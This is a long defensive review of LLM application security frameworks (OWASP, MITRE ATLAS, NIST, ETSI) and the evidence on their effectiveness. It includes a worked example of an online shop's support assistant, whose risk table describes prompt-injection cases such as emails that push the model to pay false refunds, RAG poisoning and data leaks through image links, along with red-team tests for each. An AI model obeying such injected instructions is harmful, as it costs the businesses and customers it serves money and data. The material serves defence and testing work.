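OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible. If the shop's payment code blocks a fraudulent refund, the injection has succeeded against the model but caused no loss, and the shop has little reason to report it.

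The explanation fits less well with other things OWASP and its leaders say. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better models can't explain the low count, and limits on what a fooled model can do would have to. But OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to build such limits, which suggests that many teams haven't done so yet. Published defences also give the explanation little support, since adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve tested in the work described earlier.

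The explanation is also hard to disprove, because a low count could be taken as evidence that defences work and a high count as evidence that attacks do. A fair test would compare how often injections succeed in well-defended and poorly defended applications that receive similar attacks. Vulnerability databases don't record failed attempts, so they can't provide this comparison.

#### Attacks that nobody reports

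Under-reporting would produce the same low count even if defences were poor. A fraudulent refund looks normal in the log, so the shop may notice the loss weeks later and record it as ordinary fraud. Even if it finds the injection, it has no obvious reason to report it to a vulnerability database, because those databases mainly help people who need to update installed software, and a weakness in the shop's own assistant affects nobody else's computer.

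Under-reporting affects all ten risks, but probably not equally. Researchers can examine the file that a malicious package leaves, and users notice an outage. A successful injection can be harder to notice because its only trace may be a strange passage in an email that nobody rereads.

#### Records that name the result

A third possibility is that injections are recorded under other names. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's diagram as three rings, with entry points such as prompt injection on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. One attack can pass through all three, as in the earlier case where an altered help article led to the theft of a customer's record.

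If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one label, based on the harm, they would file an injection that leaks data under sensitive information disclosure. Suppose 100 incidents start with an injection, and 60 end in a data leak, 30 in an unauthorised action and 10 in nothing worse than a rude reply. Sorting by cause would count all 100 as injections, while sorting by harm would count only 10, because the other 90 would be filed as leaks or unauthorised actions.

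The known results fit this pattern imperfectly. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, both final impacts, ranked high in the record, but so did excessive agency, which belongs in the middle ring. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) notes that the diagram uses dashed outlines for risks that belong in more than one ring, so even OWASP's division isn't strict. Giving each record several labels, as *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* does, would help, but only when the report of the incident includes its cause, which newspaper stories about leaks often omit.

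#### Accidents among the attacks

Another problem with the AI-harm database is that it includes harm caused without an attacker. A chatbot that invents a refund policy may cost a customer money and make the news, and the case would count as misinformation. This helps explain why misinformation ranks so high in a list meant for security teams. These incidents still matter, since the shop loses the same £30 whether a fraudster or the model's own mistake caused the refund.

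However, accidents can explain only part of prompt injection's low rank. It falls outside the top ten, so at least ten other categories must have had more incidents. Accidents could inflate the counts for some of them, such as misinformation and excessive agency, but malicious packages are almost always published deliberately. Excluding accidents would probably move prompt injection up a few places, but not near the top.

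Sorting by result and under-reporting are therefore at least as good explanations as strong defences, and all three could be true at once. OWASP could test the sorting explanation with fairly little effort by having people label the cause and the harm separately in a random sample of the records.

### Published flaws in LLM software

Researchers hand-sorted 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned LLM-related components. They found no new kinds of coding error specific to LLM systems. Most of the flaws matched established categories in CWE, a general catalogue of software weaknesses. The most common were injection, which in CWE mostly means older attacks such as SQL injection, and unsafe deserialisation, the problem that makes pickle files dangerous.

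The researchers then read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by OWASP's 2025 list. This time supply chain, excessive agency and prompt injection stood out, often as different stages of the same flaw. Prompt injection was easy to find in a public source once someone looked for it by name, which supports the idea that sorting by result hides it and counts against the idea that defences keep it out of public databases altogether. But the evidence is modest, because the sample was small and included none of the harm reports that OWASP also used.

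Advisories can show which kinds of mistake programmers make in widely installed software, but not how often attackers exploit them. A flaw that a researcher found and the developer fixed the same day gets one advisory, and so does a flaw that criminals used against hundreds of companies. The malicious LiteLLM versions would count as one or two entries in a database of flaws, however many computers installed them.

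These databases also miss most weaknesses in components that only one company uses. The shop's system prompt, refund limits and help articles exist nowhere else, so a weakness in them would never get a CVE number. Libraries and servers dominate this kind of evidence partly because many companies share them.

### What decoy servers record

A honeypot is a decoy server that records attacks, including the failed attempts that vulnerability databases leave out. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In January 2026 it reported 91,403 attack sessions since the previous October.

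Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. The sessions probed for badly configured gateways that would give access to commercial models at someone else's expense. The total therefore mostly reflects one burst of scanning, without which the count would have been about 11,000. Counting attackers would be more informative, but it is difficult because one attacker can use many addresses and several can share one.

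The decoys show that people search automatically for exposed model servers, so a company that puts one on the internet without a login should expect strangers to find it. This finding fits the concern about unbounded consumption better than it fits concern about attacks that rely on clever prompts. But these decoys have no customers, inbox or refund tool, so an attacker can't target them by hiding instructions in a customer complaint. The absence of indirect injections from their logs is therefore not evidence that such attacks are rare elsewhere.

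### Case studies and incident reports

The maturity labels in MITRE's ATLAS database are good evidence that an attack is practical, but they don't show which components are attacked most often. The number of case studies doesn't show this either, because it depends on who contributes them. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project, whose partners include Microsoft and several large banks, with helping to add more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of that work covered agents and LLMs, so growth in those parts of the database partly reflects the contributors' focus.

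OWASP also publishes round-ups of recent incidents. Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, quotes the one for early 2026 as finding that attackers increasingly target agents' identities, supply chains and the software that coordinates agents. One example is a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, which attackers exploited to run their own code on servers. Another is a way to steal data from the monitoring software Grafana by indirect prompt injection. The round-up helps readers spot new methods, but its editors choose notable cases, so readers can't use it to work out what share of attacks hits each component. It also comes from the same project as the Top 10, so it isn't an independent check on that list.

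Detailed investigations of single breaches are the best evidence of cause. For the LiteLLM attack, reports from the developers and PyPI trace hour by hour how the publishing passwords were stolen through a compromised scanner. An automatic classifier could not recover that from a two-line summary. But such reports exist only when the victim notices the attack, can afford to investigate and agrees to publish, so they will cover large thefts from well-known software far more often than small frauds against online shops.

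The shop can collect better figures on its own assistant than any of these sources provide. It can count the hostile emails it receives, the forbidden refunds its payment code blocks and the wrong refunds that get through, and record the cause of each separately from the loss. These counts would miss attacks that nobody notices, but they would include failed attempts, which the shop needs to tell whether a month without losses means that its defences worked or that nobody attacked.

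## How would a team apply the frameworks to one application?

The online shop can secure its support assistant by using one framework for each job. ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, sets the order of work from design to retirement. The shop can find risks with OWASP's 2026 list, choose attacks to test from MITRE's ATLAS database, and record its safeguards under the codes in NIST's SP 800-53. The shop's figures and thresholds are invented.

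SP 800-53 is much larger than the shop needs, but the team only has to look up codes for the safeguards it has chosen. A European team might prefer ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence* (2025), which, according to Cadzow (2025), applies an existing set of controls to AI products and services.

ETSI's companion guide goes through the standard's provisions for a chatbot built on a rented model, and NCSC-IE follows a public chatbot from design to retirement. Neither example describes a real deployment, so they help a team reason about its choices but don't show how long the work takes or what tends to go wrong.

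### Deciding what the assistant may do

The shop first writes down the problem it wants to solve and checks whether a simpler program would be enough. Customers describe their complaints in their own words, so a language model makes sense for reading and answering emails. The shop decides separately whether the model should also pay refunds.

ETSI's guide describes two kinds of human control. With an override, the chatbot takes an action and a person can cancel it afterwards, which suits appointments and orders for office supplies. With manual release, a person approves the action first. The guide uses this for personalised customer packages, where a mistake could cause legal trouble. Refunds are hard to recover, so manual release suits them better, at least above a certain amount.

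The guide also suggests listing every system the chatbot can reach, along with its permissions in each, and asking a security specialist what harm someone could do with that access. The team should consider what happens if the chatbot uses its connections in the wrong sequence. In the shop, the model might request a refund without first looking up the order, so the refund code has to check the order itself.

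The team then describes how data moves through the application. Each step crosses a trust boundary:

1. **Customer to context window.** Anyone can send an email. The application verifies the customer's account before it loads an order.
2. **Staff to help articles.** A second person approves each edit.
3. **Order database to context window.** The application leaves out the delivery note, which the customer typed and the assistant rarely needs.
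4. **Shop to model supplier.** The whole context window leaves the shop's computers. The application removes card numbers first.
5. **Model to refund code.** The code treats the request as if a stranger had written it.
6. **Model to customer's mail program.** The application removes images and links to other sites.
7. **Application to log.** The assistant can add entries but can't change or delete them.

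### The risk table

The team checks each boundary against OWASP's ten risks. OWASP's 2026 guide maps its risks to ATLAS, which helps the team find a technique to test. Each row needs one named owner, but in a small company one person may own several rows.

| Component | Attack and OWASP entry | Consequence | Control and SP 800-53 code | Owner | Test and ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
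| Refund tool | An email persuades the model to pay a false claim (LLM01) | Lost money | Code limits the amount and pays only the original card (AC-06) | Payments developer | LLM Prompt Injection: send varied false claims |
| Order search | An email asks for someone else's order (LLM03) | Leaked customer data | Search covers only the verified customer's orders (AC-03) | Database developer | AI Agent Tool Invocation: try to obtain a fictitious customer's order |
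| Help articles | An intruder plants a false policy (LLM05) | Wrong answers to many customers | Second person approves edits (CM-03) | Support manager | RAG Poisoning: try to publish an edit from one staff account |
| HTML reply | The model writes an image address containing private data (LLM10) | Leaked customer data | Code removes images and outside links (SI-15) | Web developer | LLM Response Rendering: check that the reply contacts no outside server |
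| Hidden context | An attacker extracts the instructions and tool descriptions (LLM08) | Better-planned attacks | Passwords stay out of the context window (IA-05) | Lead developer | Discover LLM System Information: give testers the prompt and repeat the first two tests |
| Code libraries | A supplier's package contains malware (LLM04) | Stolen passwords | Lock file with hashes (SI-07) | Lead developer | AI Supply Chain Compromise: alter a package and check that installation fails |
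| Model account | An email causes a long chain of model calls (LLM06) | Large bill or outage | Spending caps (SC-05) | Operations manager | Cost Harvesting: check that the application stops at the cap |
| Answers to customers | The model misstates the refund policy (LLM07) | Disputes and unplanned refunds | Staff review a sample of answers against the policy (SI-04) | Support manager | Fixed set of questions; no attacker needed |

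Sensitive information disclosure has no separate row in the table because it results from two attacks already listed. The edit check on help articles also covers the shop's main risk from vector search, since an attacker has to get a text into the vector store before the search can return it.

An attack's priority can differ between applications. ETSI's guide rates indirect prompt injection as high risk in a recruitment chatbot but low in one that summarises internal documents. The shop should prioritise the refund tool and order search, because mistakes there cost money or expose customers' data.

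### How high should the refund limit be?

Suppose 20 malicious emails arrive each day and 2% succeed, an average of 0.4 a day. If each success takes the maximum, the shop would lose about £200 a day on average with a £500 limit on automatic refunds, and about £10 with a £25 limit. At least one email would succeed on about a third of days, so there is about a 30% chance that the first three days pass without a loss.

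A lower limit takes more staff time. Suppose honest customers request 50 refunds a day, and each request above the limit takes an employee three minutes, or 80p at £16 an hour. The table adds this cost to the expected fraud, first with 2% of malicious emails succeeding and then with 50%. Amounts are per day, rounded to the nearest pound.

| Automatic limit | Requests staff review | Staff cost | Fraud at 2% | Total at 2% | Fraud at 50% | Total at 50% |
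|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None paid automatically | 70 | £56 | £0 | £56 | £0 | £56 |
| £25 | 30 | £24 | £10 | £34 | £250 | £274 |
| £50 | 12 | £10 | £20 | £30 | £500 | £510 |
| £100 | 6 | £5 | £40 | £45 | £1,000 | £1,005 |
| £500 | 0 | £0 | £200 | £200 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

If 2% of malicious emails succeed, the £50 limit is cheapest. But an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, and if half the emails succeed, it becomes cheapest to have staff approve every refund. A £25 limit is the better starting point because it costs only £4 a day more than the £50 limit in ordinary conditions and halves the loss if attacks succeed more often. With that limit, the customer with the £30 kettle would have to wait for a person to approve the refund.

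Attackers can also send more emails. If they send 400 a day and 2% succeed, the expected daily loss under the £25 limit is back to £200. The shop can cap its losses by sending requests to staff once it has made 30 automatic refunds in a day. Honest customers would normally use about 20 of those, and fraud could cost at most £750 a day.

These figures are based on staff catching every false claim they review, which is optimistic with 30 requests a day. If they miss many, the shop gains less from a low limit than the table shows.

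### Testing and release

ETSI's guide recommends using made-up data for development and testing, and separate connections to the model for testing and live use. To test the order search, the team creates two fictitious customers. A tester poses as one and tries to get the other's address. The team checks the record of tool calls as well as the reply, because the search might return the address even if the model doesn't repeat it.

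NCSC-IE advises setting release criteria before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. The shop might choose these:

- The refund code rejects every forbidden request on a fixed list, including £25.01, a second refund for the same item and a refund to another card.
- The order search never returns another customer's record.
- At most one of 300 varied malicious emails makes the model request an unjustified refund.
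- The assistant correctly answers at least 95 of 100 common customer questions.
- Staff have practised switching off refunds and restoring an earlier system prompt.

Testers can send forbidden requests directly to the refund code, where one try per case is enough, but testing the model takes many more attempts. If the 300 attempts were independent, one successful attack would support a true success rate below 2% with 95% confidence. This estimate covers only attacks like the ones in the test, so the testers should also rewrite failed emails and try again.

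If the assistant fails only the malicious-email test, the shop could still release it with staff approving every refund. Even if the assistant passes, staff could approve every refund for the first month, which would give the shop real figures to replace the guesses in its refund calculation. NCSC-IE's public chatbot has a similar staged release, starting with a trial among staff.

### Monitoring and response

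| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests blocked by the code | More than five a day | Read the emails and block repeat attackers |
| Automatic refunds | 30 a day | Send the rest to staff |
| Confirmed fraudulent refunds | Two in one day | Require approval for every refund |
| Conversations passed to staff | Twice the usual weekly number | Repeat the release tests |
| System prompt | Any unplanned change | Restore the approved version |

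The threshold is two fraudulent refunds because the calculation shows that above about 1.3 a day, the £25 limit costs more than having staff approve every refund. The shop also needs the cap of 30 because it may discover fraud weeks late.

If an attacker targets refunds, the person on duty switches off the refund tool and leaves the assistant answering questions. If replies are leaking data, they also replace the model's replies with prewritten messages, a fallback that ETSI's guide suggests. They then save the logs, replace any exposed passwords and restore the help articles and system prompt from a clean backup. The team then adds the attack to its release tests.

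NCSC-IE advises working out in advance which incidents the organisation must report to regulators. Under EU data protection law, for example, the shop must generally report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

ETSI's guide recommends logging less than David C suggests. It advises against keeping full prompts or replies unless the team anonymises them or needs them to investigate a problem. ETSI's chatbot keeps details such as times and session numbers for a year. The shop could keep those details for the same period and the full text for 30 days, with restricted access. It would lose some evidence about attacks discovered late, but a thief would find far less customer correspondence.

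Software updates need deadlines too. In one ETSI example, the team fixes critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. If the shop uses a three-day cooldown for new packages, its exception for security updates must be quick enough to meet the 48-hour deadline.

### Dividing the work with the model supplier

The supplier protects the weights and trains the model to resist attacks, while the shop limits what a fooled model can do. Some duties need both:

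| Duty | Model supplier | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Gives notice and keeps the old version available | Repeats the release tests before switching |
| Customer data | Protects it and deletes it on schedule | Sends only what the task needs and tells customers how it uses their data |
| Incidents | Reports breaches and outages promptly | Switches off affected functions and contacts customers |
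| Spending | Offers a cap that blocks further requests | Sets the cap and protects its API key |

Before signing up, the shop should ask the supplier:

- How long does it keep the emails, where does it store them, and which subcontractors can read them?
- Does it train models on customers' data?
- How much notice does it give of model changes, and can the shop test the new version first?
- How often do indirect injections succeed when the model reads email and calls tools, and how many attempts did the testers make?
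- How quickly does it report security incidents, and whom can the shop call?
- What evidence can it provide that it follows EN 304 223?

ETSI's guide suggests telling users about model updates at least a month ahead, so the shop should look for a supplier that gives that much notice.

A small shop probably can't negotiate a special contract with a large AI company, but it can compare standard terms and choose another supplier. In one of ETSI's examples, a chatbot's developers switch suppliers after the first one refuses to include terms on encryption, data retention and training. The shop should also check its settings after signing. NCSC-IE describes a monthly check that an AI service's opt-out from model training is still on, in case an update has reset it.

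### Retiring the assistant

When the shop replaces the assistant, it tells customers where to send their complaints and then revokes the assistant's payment login, API keys and other credentials. A login that can still issue refunds is a risk even after the model is gone. The team then deletes the assistant's data and configuration, including backups, except for records it must keep by law. NCSC-IE also recommends getting written confirmation that suppliers have deleted their copies, and recording who deleted what and when.

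### What a small team should do first

A small team should start with safeguards that work even when the model is fooled. For the shop, these are the refund limit, the restricted order search, the spending cap and a switch that turns refunds off. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury similarly says the work is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". The shop should also lock its package versions before launch, because malware in a library could bypass all these limits.

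The team next prepares the data-flow list, the risk table and the release tests, which can fit in one shared document. More elaborate defences can wait. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP groups its measures against sensitive information disclosure into tiers so that teams can adopt them gradually. Booth and colleagues describe NIST's AI profile as a starting point and advise choosing practices by risk, cost, feasibility and relevance.

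ETSI's guide shows where a small organisation can save effort. The guide's example team describes its risk assessments on a wiki page instead of running a formal risk-management programme. It uses free threat-modelling templates instead of a formal approval process, and code reviews and mentoring can replace separate courses in secure coding. Teams that rent a model can skip both publishing hashes of model files and monitoring the model's internal calculations.

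The guide also recommends no action on gradual changes in the chatbot's behaviour, because the chatbot doesn't train on users' messages. This reasoning is less convincing for a rented model, which the supplier can change. The shop should put its 100 customer questions to the chatbot again every month and after any announced update.

Even a small team has to meet the requirements in ETSI's standard to claim compliance, including keeping an inventory of its models, data and software. Some requirements take little work. For example, the small organisation in ETSI's guide meets the requirement for a vulnerability policy by publishing an email address on its website and promising to respond within 48 hours.

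## Do the frameworks make applications safer?

A framework can make an application safer only if it covers the attacks that matter, the team follows it, and its advice works. Several researchers have compared what the frameworks cover, and the UK government has surveyed what businesses do about AI security. But nobody appears to have published a study of whether LLM applications built with a framework suffer fewer or less costly attacks than similar ones built without one.

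### Do they cover the known attacks?

Cisco, which sells security products, compared existing frameworks in December 2025. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, rated them on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST's attack taxonomy | OWASP | Other companies' guidance | Cisco's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | No | Partial | No | Partial | Yes |
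| Security of AI | Yes | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Images, sound and other formats | No | Partial | No | Partial | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Everything in one framework | No | Partial | No | No | Yes |

As expected, only Cisco's own framework gets a "yes" on every row, since most of the rows restate its design principles. Some ratings are also doubtful. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking an agent's memory and tools three months earlier. Cisco's framework lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. However, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release doesn't fully link these to controls, so the shop could look up an attack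 on its refund tool and still not learn how to stop it.

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a July 2025 review by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, gives expert opinions instead of scores. The reviewers thought NIST's documents were good at identifying risks but left teams unsure how to reduce them. They found that ATLAS describes attacks well but offers too little on defence. They praised OWASP's LLM list for advice that teams can use immediately, but criticised its narrow focus on LLMs. That focus is not a drawback for the shop, because its only AI system is an LLM application.

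CoSAI called for "convergence, not proliferation". A Cisco employee co-led the group that wrote the review, and five months later Cisco published its new framework. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) and *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) also propose new frameworks. Both criticize ATLAS for cataloguing attacks without a procedure for assessing a system, and both of their frameworks include one. The criticism is fair, but anyone presenting a new framework has a reason to look for gaps in the old ones.

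Checking the frameworks against known attacks is a more direct test of coverage. *Securing AI Systems* (June 2025) did this and listed five kinds of attack that ATLAS lacked. They include property inference, which works out general facts about a model's training data, and Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. ATLAS has grown a lot since then, so some of these gaps may have closed. A company that rents its model could do little about either attack anyway.

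For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers at the University of Guelph read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, an AI toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They noted each passage that could weaken security if someone followed it as written, then rated how likely and how severe the harm would be. Four industry experts checked some of the results. The researchers found 136 concerns and reported that the AI RMF leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, while the toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

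Under the paper's formula, each percentage is the share of the researchers' own concerns about a document that they rated high or extremely high, so a document with only one concern would score 100% if they rated it high. The percentages therefore don't measure how many known attacks the documents miss. They also don't match the published counts, which give 61% for the AI RMF (17 of 28 concerns) and 63% for the toolkit (19 of 30). The researchers accept that the toolkit and ALTAI were not meant as security standards. Their examples of vague wording are more useful than the totals. For instance, the toolkit calls for "appropriate" technical measures against bias but doesn't define "appropriate".

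General frameworks can also miss AI systems that the security team doesn't know about. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) compared five of them, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with common causes of failure in public bodies. The frameworks best covered supply chains and control over where data is kept, but none dealt with employees who adopt AI tools without permission. Even if the shop secured its assistant perfectly, an employee could still leak an order history by pasting it into a personal chatbot account.

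### How many organisations follow them?

The best figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes the results as representative of businesses of all sizes.

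About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The question didn't specify a framework, so some businesses might have counted a simple rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot as a practice. It also covered every use of AI, and most of these businesses probably don't build LLM applications. Including businesses that were only considering AI lowers the figure, because they had less reason to have such practices. But even if every business with practices had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have them.

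Businesses can have security controls without holding a certificate for them. Cyber Essentials is a UK certificate for basic controls such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Only 5% of businesses reported holding it, but 24% reported technical controls in all five areas it covers. If AI security follows the same pattern, many teams may already follow much of a framework without having heard of it.

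Customers may do more than publishers to spread the frameworks. The share of large businesses that require suppliers to hold some certificate or meet some standard rose from 21% to 41% in a year, although it was 11% among businesses of all sizes. Interviewees also mentioned clients and insurers as reasons to get certified. Lack of awareness of AI risks is a more basic obstacle. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, an account of a workshop on the UK's AI code of practice, reports that many organisations already deploying AI knew very little about its specific security risks.

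Vendors' surveys are less useful. Chang and colleagues cite Cisco's own finding that 29% of companies feel fully equipped against AI threats. The Global Legal Post's *Corporate AI adoption is moving faster than compliance can keep up*, which quotes the head of the compliance company Thoropass, covers a survey in which 35% of respondents worried about a lack of audit evidence for their AI controls. Both surveys measure confidence or worry, and companies that sell security or compliance services benefit when customers feel unprepared.

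### Do those that follow them suffer less?

Comparing adopters with everyone else could be badly misleading. In DSIT's survey, 90% of large businesses required two-factor authentication, compared with 47% of all businesses. Yet 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Two-factor authentication is unlikely to have caused the difference, since large businesses have more staff for attackers to target and more people watching for attacks. Similarly, a bank that logs every tool call may report more prompt injections than a shop that keeps no logs.

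A fair study would need many similar applications. Suppose 5% of applications suffer a serious incident each year and a framework halves that rate. Researchers would need about 900 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% limit on false positives. They would also need companies to disclose their incidents. A cheaper study would randomly assign teams to build the same support assistant with or without a framework, then have independent testers attack all the assistants. This would measure resistance to the testers' attacks, but not losses in real use.

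In their paper on the Guelph audit, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) write that AI-related breaches increased by 55 in 2023, according to the AI Incident Database. The passage doesn't mention whether the breached systems complied with anything, so it doesn't support the statement in their slides that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. That statement could otherwise be read as evidence that the frameworks fail.

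Research on ordinary software offers some indirect support for frameworks. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) examined three supply-chain attacks. Intruders put malware into SolarWinds' software updates, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and someone gained the trust of the XZ Utils project and planted a backdoor. From 106 reports, the researchers identified 114 attack techniques and matched them to 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, including NIST's SSDF.

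Of the 73 tasks, 27 would counter techniques used in all three attacks. The highest-scoring tasks were role-based access control, system monitoring and boundary protection, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. The two flaws in LiteLLM's gateway support this ranking, because access control would have stopped attacks on one flaw and boundary protection would have stopped attacks on the other.

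Hamer and colleagues also found three useful tasks that were missing from all ten frameworks, including support for keeping open-source projects sustainable. A company could therefore adopt every task in the frameworks and still be vulnerable. The study establishes that the tasks should work against the techniques the attackers used, but not that companies that adopted them suffered fewer attacks.

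These findings apply to an LLM application's libraries, servers and logins, but much less to its context window. For the context window, a team has to rely on evidence about individual controls, such as direct tests of the shop's refund limit.

The UK government has started to collect more evidence on ordinary security. Its longitudinal survey of medium and large businesses could show whether breaches fall after a company improves its practices. It is also evaluating its code of practice for software vendors through a survey open until 16 December 2026, according to Cyber Exchange's *DSIT launches Software Security Code of Practice Evaluation Survey* (2025). This survey collects opinions, so it may show whether people find the code helpful but probably not whether it prevents attacks.

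### Criticisms and replies

#### Too many documents

CoSAI complains that teams spend time reconciling the terms of overlapping frameworks instead of building defences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the main AI governance frameworks as complementary because they meet different needs, from risk management to testing and certification. The shop's plan supports this view, because the four documents it used each served a different purpose, though someone first had to work out which four to use.

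Cross-mappings, which match the requirements of one document to those of another, can reduce the duplication. For example, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act in one taxonomy. But mappings can be hard to use together. Hamer and colleagues found 183 mappings between security frameworks and used some of them to build 125 chains from attack techniques to their list of tasks, but only 17 of the chains contained usable data. Mappings also need updating whenever either document changes, as when OWASP renumbered its list.

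#### Too general to test

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) objects that the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act tell organisations to assess risks without telling them how. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) adds that a company can fully comply with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. It points out that aviation regulators issue airworthiness certificates rather than only asking airlines to map their risks.

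NIST deliberately left the methods open so that very different organisations could use the same framework. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because a supplier can change a rented model overnight, unlike an aircraft, and regulators have no agreed failure rate for prompt injection to certify against. Critics are still right that a buyer learns little from a supplier saying it "follows the AI RMF".

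Tests can make general advice more specific. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends turning each OWASP risk into tests, recording each test's prompt, output and verdict, and using NIST's framework to organise the programme and its evidence. The shop's risk table already pairs most of OWASP's risks with tests. ETSI's document for assessing conformance to its standard has a similar purpose, but conformance tests can only check what the standard requires. ETSI sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so two assistants could both conform even if attacks succeeded much more often against one of them.

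#### Too slow

NIST's drafts have missed several deadlines, and participants in the workshop on the UK code warned that even year-old risk assessments may be out of date. An interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) rejects ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, as "point-in-time" and unsuited to AI. That is one person's opinion, and the standard does require regular reviews. But yearly audits could easily miss a model update that changes an assistant's behaviour a week after an audit.

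Attendees at a NIST workshop in January 2026 also discussed how to keep the Cyber AI Profile stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Stability is valuable to a company that has written a framework into its contracts. A sensible compromise is to update lists of attacks often and lists of controls rarely. MITRE already updates ATLAS, its list of attacks, monthly, while the control of least privilege has needed new guidance for AI but no new requirement.

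#### Compliance mistaken for safety

Some organisations seek certificates mainly for commercial reasons. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that it was considering Cyber Essentials Plus as "a means to an end" because insurers increasingly ask for it. Organisations also don't always enforce the requirements they have. An employee of a medium-sized business said they had pointed out that a new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, but the company bought it anyway.

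Independent technical checks are the best answer to this criticism. Cyber Essentials Plus includes one, but only 2% of businesses reported meeting that standard. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways to improve AI security. The experts ranked specifications for the most rigorous red-team tests second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.

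#### The value of a shared vocabulary

Even a framework that a team follows loosely can give people common names for problems. If the shop asks a supplier how often indirect prompt injections succeed, the supplier can answer without first working out what the shop means. CoSAI lists unified taxonomies and shared baselines among the field's greatest needs. These would also help researchers measure whether frameworks work, since no one can compare incident rates across companies that record the same attack under different names.
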